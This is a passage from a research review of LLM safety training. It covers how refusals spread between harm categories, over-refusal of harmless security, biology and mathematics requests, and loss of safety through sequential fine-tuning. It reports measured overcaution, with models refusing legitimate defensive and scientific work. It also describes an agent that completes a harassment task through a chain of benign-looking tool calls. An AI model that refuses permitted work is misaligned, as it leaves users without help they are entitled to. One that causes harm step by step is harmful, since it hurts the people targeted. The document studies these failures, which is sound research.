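Xue and colleagues found the same trend in Llama 2, which they trained on refusals that follow a few words of apparent compliance. Part of the fall there occurred because the rewording also made the requests look less risky. Before safety training, Llama 2 refused 22.2% of the triggers and only 3.2% of the level 3 prompts. Subtracting these rates still leaves a fall from 44.8 points for the triggers to 28.5 for the level 3 prompts, with α = 0.2.

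These tests use prompts that closely resemble the training prompts. To test prompts from other sources, the researchers used Koala, a set of general user requests, and compared Llama 2's internal states for each request with its states for the triggers. The internal states for requests Llama 2 refused were closer to those for the triggers than the states for requests it answered were. This is consistent with refusals spreading by similarity, but a correlation doesn't establish that the triggers caused the refusals.

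### Harmless contrast data

One remedy is to train the model to answer harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Meta did this for Llama 3 in 2024. It collected adversarial prompts, which try to get a harmful answer, and paired them with refusals or other safe responses. It also collected borderline prompts, such as a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend, and paired them with helpful answers. Meta used a higher proportion of borderline prompts for the more difficult risk areas.

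Meta judged each mixture by its false refusal rate and its violation rate, which is close to the harm rate used here. Its 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to reach comparable safety. The larger model was also better at distinguishing adversarial from borderline prompts, so it achieved a better balance between the two rates. Meta's published rates combine all harm categories, so they don't show whether training on borderline prompts about hacking also reduced refusals of biology questions.

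Some newer methods change how developers write borderline prompts. Others, such as OpenAI's safe-completion training, change how the model responds to harmful requests. Xue and colleagues used the triggers they had extracted as the harmless examples in the training data. They compared these 248 matched examples with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca. The table gives the results for the Llama 3 model after supervised fine-tuning.

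| Test | Before safety training | With Alpaca | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: general requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refused: harmless prompts from JailbreakBench | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Refused: school mathematics | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refused: database tasks | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Refused: difficult OR-Bench prompts | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Attack success: SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
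| Attack success: HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

The matched examples lowered refusals of harmless prompts on every test, although there were about 90 times fewer of them. They also slightly raised the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse. This increase was larger after reinforcement learning, where the rate on SORRY-Bench was 8.2% with Alpaca and 25.3% with the matched examples. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they may have counted some safe replies as successful attacks.

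They also claim that their method brings refusals of harmless prompts below the level before safety training. But in their own results, across four training set-ups and five tests of harmless prompts, the refusal rate with matched examples was higher than the starting rate in 16 of 20 comparisons and lower in only two.

The Alpaca results are also surprisingly bad. The model refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems, so it had learned to refuse almost everything, despite training on 22,000 ordinary examples. With a similar amount of ordinary data, Lu and colleagues' Llama-3-8B model refused fewer than half of the OR-Bench prompts, though that selection may have been easier. A better-tuned mixture with Alpaca would probably narrow the gap. Xue and colleagues suggest that the large improvement on database tasks comes from words such as "drop" and "inject", which sound dangerous but have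 ordinary technical meanings. This can't explain the equally large improvement in mathematics.

A further test gives stronger support for matching. The researchers replaced the triggers in the training data with their level 2 or level 3 versions. Refusals of Koala requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6% and 60.3%, about as high as with Alpaca, while attack success on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to 3.5% and 4.2%. Harmless examples therefore lost most of their benefit when they became only slightly less similar to the harmful ones. On this evidence, a developer who doubles the cyber refusals would do better to write harmless versions of the new cyber prompts than to add more general instructions.

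### Borderline prompts for 44 categories

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger set, with about 16,000 borderline prompts across 44 harm categories. A language model extracted the people, places, objects and concepts from toxic prompts and mapped their relationships. A second model used this map to write a prompt that sounded harmful but wasn't, and a third judged whether it was safe. The second model wrote in rounds, using feedback from each failed attempt. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one of several other models refused it and a final check confirmed it was harmless.

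The training responses in *FalseReject* are longer than a normal answer. Each one separates the safe reading of the question from the unsafe one, answers the first in detail, warns about the second and ends with a summary. The researchers fine-tuned base models on about 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 from *FalseReject*. For some models the general data came from Tulu 3, a collection of ordinary instructions, and for others from OpenThoughts, a collection of worked reasoning. Higher is better in every column.

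| Model and general data | OR-Bench, without → with | FalseReject test, without → with | Safety on SORRY-Bench, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Tulu 3 | 53.3% → 77.5% | 65.5% → 99.2% | 91.8% → 94.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, Tulu 3 | 44.6% → 64.7% | 57.4% → 98.8% | 94.7% → 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OpenThoughts | 97.8% → 99.9% | 96.7% → 100% | 44.4% → 96.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, OpenThoughts | 98.3% → 100% | 97.3% → 100% | 32.9% → 97.8% |

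The gains on OR-Bench are more informative than those on the *FalseReject* test, whose prompts came from the same process as the training data. The OpenThoughts models at first answered almost everything, including most harmful requests, but surprisingly, adding 1,300 harmless questions to their training data made them safe. The answers to those questions explained what would be unsafe, which evidently taught the models how to handle harmful requests too. Contrast data can therefore lower the harm rate as well as the false refusal rate, depending on what the answers contain.

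However, the scoring favors this kind of training. Zhang and colleagues count a cautious partial answer as a success for both harmless and harmful prompts, so a model that answered every question this way would score 100% on both. The training responses are also guarded, so some of the improvement may come from models replacing refusals with warnings and general information, which a user with a harmless question might still find unhelpful.

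Zhang and colleagues also tested 29 released models and found no consistent effect of size. Llama-3.2-1B complied fully with 78.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 56.3% for Llama-3.1-405B. This doesn't contradict Meta's finding, because Meta compared how models of different sizes responded to a range of safety mixtures, whereas released models may also differ in the mixtures their developers chose.

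### Explanations without refusal statements

A developer can also reduce over-refusal by changing the training responses to harmful prompts. A typical refusal has a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested these parts separately. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 harmful prompts, and used a larger language model to rewrite the 256 responses for each version.

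In one pair of versions, they also varied how specific the rationale was. For a request to make counterfeit money, the specific rationale is a warning that counterfeiting is illegal, while the generic one is a warning about "this kind of behavior". In the table, each borderline cell gives the figure from XSTest first, then the figure from OKTest, a similar test. The harmful cells give results from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, two sets of harmful requests.

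| Responses in the safety data | Llama-3.1-8B: borderline answered | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful answered | Mistral-7B: borderline answered | Mistral-7B: harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39 / 41% | 2 / 2% | 49 / 55% | 1 / 0% |
| Statement only | 48 / 44% | 3 / 2% | 56 / 53% | 5 / 1% |
| Statement at the end | 60 / 54% | 2 / 4% | 60 / 60% | 3 / 2% |
| Rationale only | 71 / 60% | 2 / 6% | 75 / 77% | 4 / 6% |
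| Generic rationale | 66 / 60% | 3 / 2% | 69 / 79% | 4 / 3% |
| Specific rationale | 80 / 72% | 4 / 5% | 83 / 85% | 6 / 8% |

Leaving out the statement raised Llama's answer rate on XSTest prompts from 39% to 71%. Moving it to the end achieved about two thirds of that gain, so its position matters too. Adding a rationale after an opening refusal didn't help much, if at all. Kim and Kim's judge counted partial refusals and overly cautious replies as failures to answer, a stricter standard than the one for *FalseReject*. Kim and Kim report the same trend with larger safety datasets.

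This fits the gradient theory's prediction that refusals with the same opening spread easily between prompts. A response that begins "Counterfeiting money is illegal" is useful only after a prompt about counterfeiting, so training on it should affect other prompts less.

By the same reasoning, a stock refusal may also carry protection from one harm category to another, so a developer who removes it could lose some of that protection. Models trained on a rationale alone did answer slightly more harmful requests, up to 6% on MaliciousInstruct. But on tests designed to get around refusals, the average rate of unsafe answers fell slightly, from 21% to 20% in Llama and from 16% to 15% in Mistral. The 256 training prompts were a sample from a general safety dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how well rationales for cyber requests would protect against biological misuse.

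### Defensive security

Models are especially prone to over-refusing security requests because defenders study the same tools and weaknesses that attackers use. For *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

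The refusal rate depended strongly on the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack, 34.3% about analysing malware, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities, 18.9% about responding to an incident and none about reading logs.

Prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" had a refusal rate of 30.5%, compared with 11.2% for other prompts. Campbell and colleagues call this vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal, but the overall refusal rate of 12.2% implies that only about 5% of prompts contained such words, so roughly seven in eight refusals must have come from prompts without them. A classifier that used only these words and claims of authorisation to predict refusals scored 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One that used a numerical representation of each prompt's meaning scored 0.83. As in the trigger experiment, similarity of content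 seems to matter more than particular words.

Users who said they were authorised, for example by mentioning that they were on the defending team, had 21.8% of their prompts refused, compared with 11.6% for other prompts. The statements themselves probably caused some of these refusals, even if users made them mainly with riskier requests, because the rate fell to 13.7% when the researchers removed the statements and tried the same tasks again. Attackers often make false claims of this kind, so safety data with many such attacks could teach a model to distrust anyone who gives a reason for a request.

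An attacker and a defender may send exactly the same prompt, and no contrast data can teach a model to tell them apart by its content. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers weigh what an answer would contribute to an attack against its value for defence and how often legitimate users need it. Under such a policy, a developer would deliberately accept that the model sometimes refuses a harmless user or answers a harmful one.

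### Life sciences

Biology has the same problem, and several groups published tests for it in 2026. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. Each set keeps the task the same and changes the target. In one set, the user wants a protein that binds to a human receptor, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin on the US list of controlled agents. The researchers, who work for a company in the field, tested 19 models in May 2026.

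The models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of all prompts. This range includes both harmless and riskier prompts, so it is not a false refusal rate. It isn't clear that a model should refuse even the riskiest prompts, since a protein that binds a toxin could help detect or neutralise it.

A better measure is how well refusals separate the risk levels. On the index that Weidener and colleagues used, where 1 is perfect, Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskiest prompts, which suggests that its additional refusals were mostly of safer ones. But nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models gave the same reason, and the researchers think they came from the service through which users reach the model rather than from the model itself. If so, the low score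 is weak evidence about the effects of Anthropic's safety data.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) divides biology more finely. Experts wrote 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics, 149 on research that could be used for good or harm, and 144 harmless ones, including general questions about risky subjects. Models should refuse the first two groups for ordinary users and answer the third. Marshall and colleagues argue that models can refuse the dangerous minority of topics without closing off the rest of biology. Comparisons between released models can support this claim, but they can't show how a given model would respond to the harmless prompts if its developer trained it on more biology refusals.

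Agents also have difficulty telling harmless requests from harmful ones. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and agent software on routine biology tasks and on tasks with a hidden hazard. The agents refused a significant share of the routine tasks and missed many of the hazards. The paper attributes both failures to agents relying on wording, since an agent may stop at an alarming keyword but overlook a danger inside a protein structure file.

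A separate filter can block dangerous biology requests without changing the model's parameters, so it avoids the spread of refusals through training. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a specialised biosecurity filter in front of three models. The filter blocked 1.0% of 300 harmless protein prompts and left the false refusal rate on XSTest unchanged. Llama Guard, a general filter, blocked 11.3% of the same prompts. The biosecurity filter's detection rate fell to 92.0% when users disguised dangerous requests as legitimate research.

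### Medicine, chemistry, law and finance

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, directly compared several fields using prompts that included documents found by a search system. They combined harmless and harmful questions with three, five or seven passages, some of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%.

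Llama refused harmless chemical questions most often, followed by medical and legal ones. Cybersecurity was among the least affected fields. Qwen refused few harmless questions, mainly about finance. The test had only about 44 harmless questions per field, so small differences between fields are weak evidence.

The passages, rather than the questions, caused most of Llama's refusals. Llama seldom refused when all the passages were harmless, but it refused much more often when some were harmful. The ranking of fields by its refusal rate may therefore reflect how alarming the harmful passages were in each field as much as any bias in its safety training.

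The harmless cybersecurity questions in the retrieval test were general, such as how to design a secure application, while the student defenders asked about real malware and weaknesses. This difference may explain why the test found a low refusal rate for cybersecurity even though the defenders received refusals. A ranking of fields by false refusal rate depends heavily on how close the test prompts come to harmful ones. To compare fields fairly, researchers would need prompts that are similarly close to harmful ones in each field, as *RefusalBench* attempts within protein design.

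### Effects of one category's data on other fields

None of these measurements shows which safety data caused the refusals. No one appears to have published an experiment that adds safety data for one harm category and then measures false refusals separately in several fields. Even studies of selective refusal tend to use a single harmless test. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a method for making a model refuse chosen categories, uses data on crime planning, hate speech, health consultation, legal opinion and sexual content, but only one general set of harmless instructions. That set could not show whether a model that learned to refuse legal opinions also became more likely to refuse harmless medical questions.

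The closest available evidence suggests that narrow safety data can cause refusals well outside its topic. López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model to refuse political manipulation, and it also refused most of XSTest, which isn't a test of political prompts. The unlearning experiments suggest that the size of this effect depends on the category or on how varied its examples are.

Some evidence suggests that harmless examples in one field reduce over-refusal in another, but this too is uncertain. The 248 matched examples of Xue and colleagues were harmless versions of harmful requests, and the model trained on them refused far fewer mathematics and database tasks than the one trained on Alpaca. In the image experiment by Shayegani and colleagues, the model trained only on direct-harm data seldom refused harmless requests about bias, although its training data contained no such requests.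 But the data also contained no refusals about bias, so the model may have had little over-refusal there to correct.

Four training runs from the same starting model would answer both questions for a pair of fields. One would use the original safety mixture, another would add cyber refusals, a third would add harmless security questions, and the last would add both. Testing all four on harmless security and biology prompts would show whether the refusals spread to biology, and whether the security questions alone were enough to prevent that spread. The tests would have to be fairly large. With the 144 harmless prompts in *BioTIER*, a rise in the false refusal rate from 5% to 10% would be about seven more refusals, and the standard error of the difference would be about 3 percentage points if the two results were independent.

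## Experiments on the order of training

A developer who writes new cyber refusals also has to decide when the model trains on them. The refusals can form a separate stage after a stage of biology refusals, come before or after training on ordinary tasks such as coding, or be mixed with all the other data in a single stage. Most published experiments on order concern safety training and ordinary tasks. They show that later training on harmless data often weakens earlier safety training, and that replaying a little of the safety data prevents most of the damage. There is almost no direct evidence on what happens when safety training for one harm category follows safety training for another.

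### Why order matters

To first order, two small training steps have the same combined effect whichever comes first, because their parameter changes add. Any difference comes from curvature, since the first step changes the gradient that the second step follows.

Suppose a model with parameters θ takes one step of size η on category A and then one on category B. Let g_A and g_B be the two loss gradients at θ, and let H_A and H_B be the curvatures, written as matrices of second derivatives. The first step moves the parameters by −η g_A. At the new point, the gradient for B is about g_B − η H_B g_A, so the second step ends at

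θ_AB ≈ θ − η g_A − η g_B + η² H_B g_A.

Training on B first gives the same expression with A and B exchanged:

θ_BA ≈ θ − η g_A − η g_B + η² H_A g_B.

Subtracting one from the other leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

In the invented two-parameter model, the gradient was (3, 1) for cyber refusals and (2, 2) for biology refusals, with η = 0.01. Suppose the biology loss has a curvature of 20 along the first parameter and the cyber loss has none. A cyber step moves that parameter by −0.03, which reduces the biology gradient there from 2 to 1.4. The biology step then moves the parameter by −0.014, instead of the −0.02 it would have moved if it came first. The final values of the parameter therefore differ by 0.006 between the two orders, after a total movement of about 0.05.

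The gap is small when the steps are small, or when each loss has little curvature in the direction of the other's step. It is also small when the two terms nearly cancel, as they would for two almost identical datasets.

Order can matter far more when the stages are long. If each stage has 100 steps, reversing the stages swaps the order of 10,000 pairs of steps, since every step on A changes place relative to every step on B. With constant gradients and curvature, the gap between the two orders would be 10,000 times as large as for single steps, while the weights would move only 100 times as far. Real gradients change long before the stages end, so the formula can't predict the size of the gap, but it explains why a small difference can build up. If the steps alternate between A and B instead, changing which goes first makes only 100 swaps. Mixing the data in one stage therefore removes most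 of the effect of order.

A long second stage also continues until its own loss is low, and nothing in it keeps the first loss low.

### Safety before or after one ordinary task

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on pairs of tasks, one safety task and one ordinary task, in both orders. The safety tasks were labeling statements about demographic groups as toxic or not, answering questions without relying on stereotypes, and responding well when someone objects to an offensive remark. The ordinary tasks were school science questions and two sets of common-sense questions. Each stage had 100 training steps, and the researchers averaged the results of three runs.

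The table gives the final safety score, as a percentage, when safety training came last and when it came first.

| Ordinary task | Toxicity, last / first | Bias, last / first | Dialogue, last / first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC) | 90.8 / 84.3 | 97.7 / 54.6 | 98.1 / 94.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.4 / 87.2 | 97.8 / 51.2 | 96.7 / 96.6 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 91.0 / 53.1 | 98.2 / 84.5 | 98.7 / 93.1 |

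Safety scores were lower in all nine pairs when safety training came first. This alone is unsurprising, because a model usually does best on what it learned last. A better test is how many points the model loses on whichever task it learned first. It lost between 0.8 and 46.9 points on safety tasks and at most 16.9 points on ordinary tasks. The safety loss was larger in every pair.

Some of that difference reflects how far each score could fall before reaching chance. CommonsenseQA 2.0 has yes/no answers, so guessing would score 50%, and the model scored only about 61% after training on it. Toxicity training then cut the score to 52%. In the reverse order, the toxicity score fell from 91% to 53%, also close to guessing, so in both orders the second stage erased nearly all of the first stage's gain over guessing.

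Ung and colleagues explain the larger safety losses by curvature. At the end of the first stage, the gradient of its loss is close to zero, so a later movement Δ of the parameters changes that loss by about

½ Δ · H_A Δ ≤ ½ ρ |Δ|²,

where ρ is the largest curvature in any direction. Forgetting should therefore be worst when the first task ends in a sharp minimum and the second moves the parameters a long way. The curvature was much higher for the toxicity and bias tasks than for the ordinary ones. Across the six tasks, it accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting, although six points are few for such an estimate. A higher learning rate in the second stage also increased forgetting, as the formula predicts.

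A short third training stage with only 5% of the safety data nearly restored the original safety scores, much as a few examples did in the safety-routing study. However, two of the three safety tasks used short, fixed answers, and none trained the model to refuse dangerous requests.

### Six orders of three tasks

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, October 2026) extended the test to three ordinary tasks in all six orders. The tasks were completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions, with 5,000 examples each. The starting models were released versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B that already had some safety training.

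In the runs with replay, the researchers added the same 500 examples to every stage. Of these, 350 paired a harmful prompt with a refusal and 150 paired a borderline prompt with a helpful answer. The table gives the harm rate on 240 HarmBench prompts after the last stage.

| Order of tasks | Mistral | Llama | Mistral with replay | Llama with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the three tasks | 52.1% | 5.8% | – | – |
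| Code, summaries, science | 76.2% | 43.3% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Science, summaries, code | 57.9% | 19.6% | 8.3% | 2.1% |
| Summaries, code, science | 74.6% | 52.1% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Code, science, summaries | 73.8% | 33.8% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Summaries, science, code | 67.1% | 24.6% | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| Science, code, summaries | 62.5% | 27.9% | 8.8% | 0.8% |

Without replay, every order made both models more harmful. The final harm rates varied by 18 percentage points in Mistral and 32 in Llama, although all six versions of each model had trained on the same examples. Three repeats of the first order in the table gave standard deviations of only 1.3 and 2.5 points, so chance in training is unlikely to explain these ranges. When the researchers repeated the Mistral runs with another random seed, training on science last again gave the highest average harm rate and training on code last gave the lowest,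 but the gap shrank from 13 points to 8.

The last task seems to matter most. Whenever code was the most recent task, the harm rate was between 58% and 67% in Mistral and between 20% and 30% in Llama, whatever had come before. As a result, training on the same code data could raise or lower the rate. In Llama, it raised the rate from 5.8% to 30.4% when code was the first task, but lowered it from 38.8% to 24.6% when code came after summaries and science. The rate may have fallen because training on code made the model's answers to harmful requests worse and the judge counted those as safe, rather than because the model began refusing again.

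The effect of science questions also depended on what came before them, but differently in the two models. They added about 5 points to Llama's harm rate when they came first and 13 or 22 points when they came last. In Mistral, they added 13 points when they came first and only 4 or 8 when they came last, perhaps because the rate was already above 65% by then. The damage a task does alone is therefore a poor predictor of its effect in a sequence.

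### Replay and its cost

The replay runs in the table combine two methods, which Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested separately. The first trains the model on the written refusals and helpful answers. The second, distillation, trains it to give the same token scores on those examples as it did before the first task. The next table averages the results from the first three training orders. False refusal rates come from XSTest and a difficult part of OR-Bench.

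| Training | Mistral: harm rate | Mistral: false refusals, XSTest / OR-Bench | Llama: harm rate | Llama: false refusals, XSTest / OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the three tasks | 52.1% | 4.8 / 13.0% | 5.8% | 4.8 / 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 2.8 / 3.9% | 38.3% | 3.5 / 11.1% |
| Written responses | 1.0% | 28.0 / 66.4% | 1.2% | 24.9 / 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 7.9 / 18.1% | 4.9% | 4.5 / 74.9% |
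| Both | 7.1% | 17.3 / 60.5% | 1.4% | 10.5 / 72.3% |

Distillation kept each model close to its starting behavior, including Mistral's high harm rate and Llama's high false refusal rate. Training on the written responses made Mistral far safer than it was before the tasks, so it was more like new safety training than a replay of old training. It also raised the false refusal rate on OR-Bench fivefold. Scores on the three ordinary tasks barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would not notice the extra refusals.

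Replacing some of the refusals with helpful answers reduced false refusals. With 250 of each in the combined method, Mistral's false refusal rate on OR-Bench was 11 to 15 percentage points lower across the two training orders tested, but its harm rate was 1 to 6 points higher.

Replay also made order matter less. With the combined method, final harm rates varied by less than 3 points in either model, though they were near zero and had little room to vary. The distillation runs are more informative because Mistral's harm rate stayed far from zero. The standard deviation of that rate across the three orders was 3.8 points, compared with 10.1 without replay.

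The researchers also tracked each model's refusal direction. In Mistral, distillation left the direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original. Training on the written responses lowered the similarity to 0.72 and produced a much lower harm rate. In Llama, erasing the direction removed 71% of refusals after distillation but only 6% after training on the written responses. The new refusals may therefore depend on different parts of the model than the old ones, although erasing a direction taken from another layer might have removed more of the new refusals.

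Alssum, Itani and colleagues compared a wider set of methods in *Unforgotten Safety* (December 2025). They first trained Llama 2 7B on 5,000 refusals and 5,000 answers to harmless but risky-looking prompts. They then trained it on one ordinary task: mathematics, judging the sentiment of film reviews, or code. The table gives the harm rate, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts, followed by the score on the task.

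| Method in the second stage | Mathematics | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8% | 6.2 / 95.4% | 46.4 / 20.7% |
| Distillation on stored safety examples (DER) | 0.5 / 22.0% | 0.7 / 94.4% | 0.5 / 18.9% |
| Replay with an added unlearning step (Refresh) | 0.2 / 22.0% | 0.2 / 87.3% | 0.0 / 20.1% |
| Removal of gradient conflict with safety examples (A-GEM) | 0.9 / 22.6% | 1.6 / 95.4% | 0.4 / 20.7% |
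| Penalty on changing important parameters (EWC) | 44.8 / 23.8% | 1.6 / 92.2% | 8.7 / 8.5% |
| Distillation on the task data alone (LwF) | 2.7 / 20.4% | 2.1 / 94.5% | 4.3 / 18.9% |
| Merging the models from both stages (MagMax) | 16.0 / 22.8% | 2.2 / 90.4% | 9.3 / 14.6% |

The three methods that kept some safety examples held the harm rate below 2% on every task. They needed only 250 examples for mathematics and sentiment and 500 for code. Distillation gave a much lower harm rate here than in the Mistral study because it copied a model that had just learned to refuse. In both studies, distillation mostly preserved the model's existing behaviour.

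A-GEM, which applies the first-order gradient result directly, worked well on harmless data but less well when a tenth of the new data showed harmful answers. Its harm rate rose to between 6.8% and 16.6%, compared with 1.7% to 5.9% for distillation on stored examples and 77% to 87% for ordinary fine-tuning. When a fifth of the mathematics data was harmful, A-GEM's harm rate reached 55.6%. The reported rates for LwF are identical with and without the harmful data on all three tasks, which may be a copying error.

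Alssum and colleagues also tested the simplest form of mixing, which is to add safety examples to the new data and train on everything together. When a tenth of the data was harmful, the harm rates were 5.8% to 7.2%. Pham and colleagues also mixed their data in one stage. Neither study compared this with training on the same data in separate stages, so neither measures how much safety a developer would gain by mixing everything from the start.

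### Choosing later data that does less damage

Replay requires safety examples, which a company adapting someone else's model may not have. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues instead tried to protect safety by selecting which ordinary data to train on (*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, April 2026). They calculated the length of each training example's gradient, which tends to be large when the model's usual answer differs greatly from the one in the data. Many of the examples with long gradients were questions with very short answers, while the models usually give long ones. They kept the 20% of examples in each batch whose gradients were closest to the median length.

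Three models were each trained on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The harm rates below were measured on a public set of harmful requests and averaged over the four stages.

| Model | All examples | Random selection | Medium gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

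On HarmBench, selecting examples with medium gradients cut Llama's harm rate from 27.8% to 5.0%. Random selection also helped, so training on less data probably explains part of the reduction. The rest fits the curvature formula, in which damage grows with how far the parameters move. But step length can't be the only cause, because capping gradient length during training lowered Qwen2.5's harm rate only to 31.2%. Selecting the examples with the smallest gradients gave even lower harm rates but reduced scores on the ordinary tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Bach and colleagues report that their method also helps with other task orders.

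The choice of safety data may also affect how long the protection lasts. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety training is more fragile when its data resemble the later task. From about 7,800 safety examples, they selected the 1,000 or 5,000 that were most or least similar to the later data, based on a model's internal states. They safety-trained Llama 2 on each selection, then fine-tuned it on one of four datasets: two ordinary tasks, a set of 100 harmless questions answered with lists, and a set of 100 harmful answers.

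The least similar safety data gave a lower final harm rate in 15 of 16 comparisons across two model sizes. The exception was the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 safety examples and then on the harmful answers. The researchers report that the largest benefit was 10.33 points, although two of their comparisons on the 100-example datasets show slightly larger benefits.

The average benefit was much smaller. In the 7-billion-parameter model it was about 2.6 points, and the test had about 300 prompts, so most of the individual differences could be due to chance. In the 13-billion-parameter model it was about 6.9 points, but the models with the least similar safety data were already about 5.8 points safer before the later training began, so little of that 6.9-point benefit can be due to more durable safety.

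Using more safety data and replaying some of it in later training had larger effects than selecting examples by similarity. After general instruction training, the smaller model had a harm rate of 44.7% with the 5,000 most similar safety examples, 39.7% with the 5,000 least similar, and 32.3% with all of them. When safety examples made up 3% of the later training data, the rates for the two sets of 5,000 fell to 27.7% and 17.3%. A developer would therefore gain more from keeping all the safety data and replaying a little of it than from removing examples that resemble a customer's task.

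### One harm category after another

A limited search found no experiment that trains a model on several harm categories in sequence and retests the earlier ones after each stage. Studies that train models on ordinary tasks are an imperfect substitute, but they show that a model can become less safe even when the later data contain nothing harmful. A model trained to refuse dangerous biology requests may therefore refuse fewer of them after later training on something else.

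But a stage of cyber refusals differs from a stage of mathematics because it continues to train the model to refuse. If the gradients for cyber and biology refusals have a positive inner product, the cyber stage should strengthen the biology refusals. The replay results also suggest this, since adding refusals to each stage lowered the harm rate rather than just keeping it steady. However, those refusals came from a general collection, so they may have included examples from the tested categories. A sequence of refusal stages also seems likely to increase over-refusal, as the written refusals did in Mistral.

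Earlier refusals are more at risk if the later stage teaches the model to answer. A cyber stage might do this through partial answers, or through many harmless security questions included to limit over-refusal. Hsiung and colleagues' later datasets also trained the model to answer, so their finding is relevant here. It suggests that harmless security questions would weaken cyber refusals more than biology refusals. It doesn't imply that two similar sets of refusals would weaken each other, and the gradient theory predicts the opposite.

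Models may also forget some harm categories more than others. When Ung and colleagues trained a model on toxicity and then on one of three ordinary tasks, it lost the most accuracy on statements about Muslims, whichever task came second. In the most uneven case, the loss for one group was 10 points greater than the average. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports a similar pattern in safety examples. When the later data included harmful answers, models forgot some of the same examples regardless of the later task or the proportion of harmful data.

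The closest test by harm category is *SPQR* (2025), which compares safety methods for image generators before and after harmless fine-tuning, across five categories of unsafe content. Two methods lost their protection almost equally in every category, while four others showed a milder but still general decline. Because the fine-tuning data were ordinary, the study shows how models forget safety training in several categories at once, but not how training on one category affects another.

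Existing results could partly answer this question for text models. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado released the prompts, responses and judges' labels from their experiments, so a researcher could calculate harm rates by category for each task order. Only large differences would be visible, because a harm rate of 50% on HarmBench's 21 harassment prompts has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. A direct test with three harm categories would take seven training runs, one for each of the six orders and one with all the data mixed. It would also need larger test sets for both harmful and harmless requests.

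## Transfer to agents that use tools

The safety of an agent depends on what it does with its tools as well as on what it writes, and a series of ordinary steps can add up to harm. *SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to look through a woman's Instagram posts for an unprofessional picture, find a contact address for her employer and report her. Searching, downloading a picture and sending an email are all common tasks, so an agent that judged only the next step could carry out this harassment without reaching a step that looked harmful.

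An agent can respond safely in more ways than a chat model can. It can refuse at the start, stop partway, ask what the user intends, or do only the harmless part, so harm becomes a matter of degree. AgentHarm, a public test with 11 harm categories, scores each task mostly by whether the agent made particular tool calls correctly. The average score is therefore lower both when an agent refuses and when it tries to do the harmful task but fails.

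Models that reliably refuse harmful requests in chat may not do so as agents. In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash refused about 90% or more of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a chat test. On AgentHarm, which tests agents that use tools, they refused only 18.2% and 9.1%, respectively. The two tests use different requests, so tool use may not explain the whole gap.

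Developers who add a harm category to an agent's training often add a new form of task too. Suppose a developer trains an agent to refuse hacking tasks that involve tools, and the agent then refuses more biology tasks. The agent may have learned something about harm that applies to both topics, or it may just have become more likely to refuse any task with tools. An experiment has to vary the topic and the form of the task separately to distinguish these explanations.

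### From written refusals to tool calls

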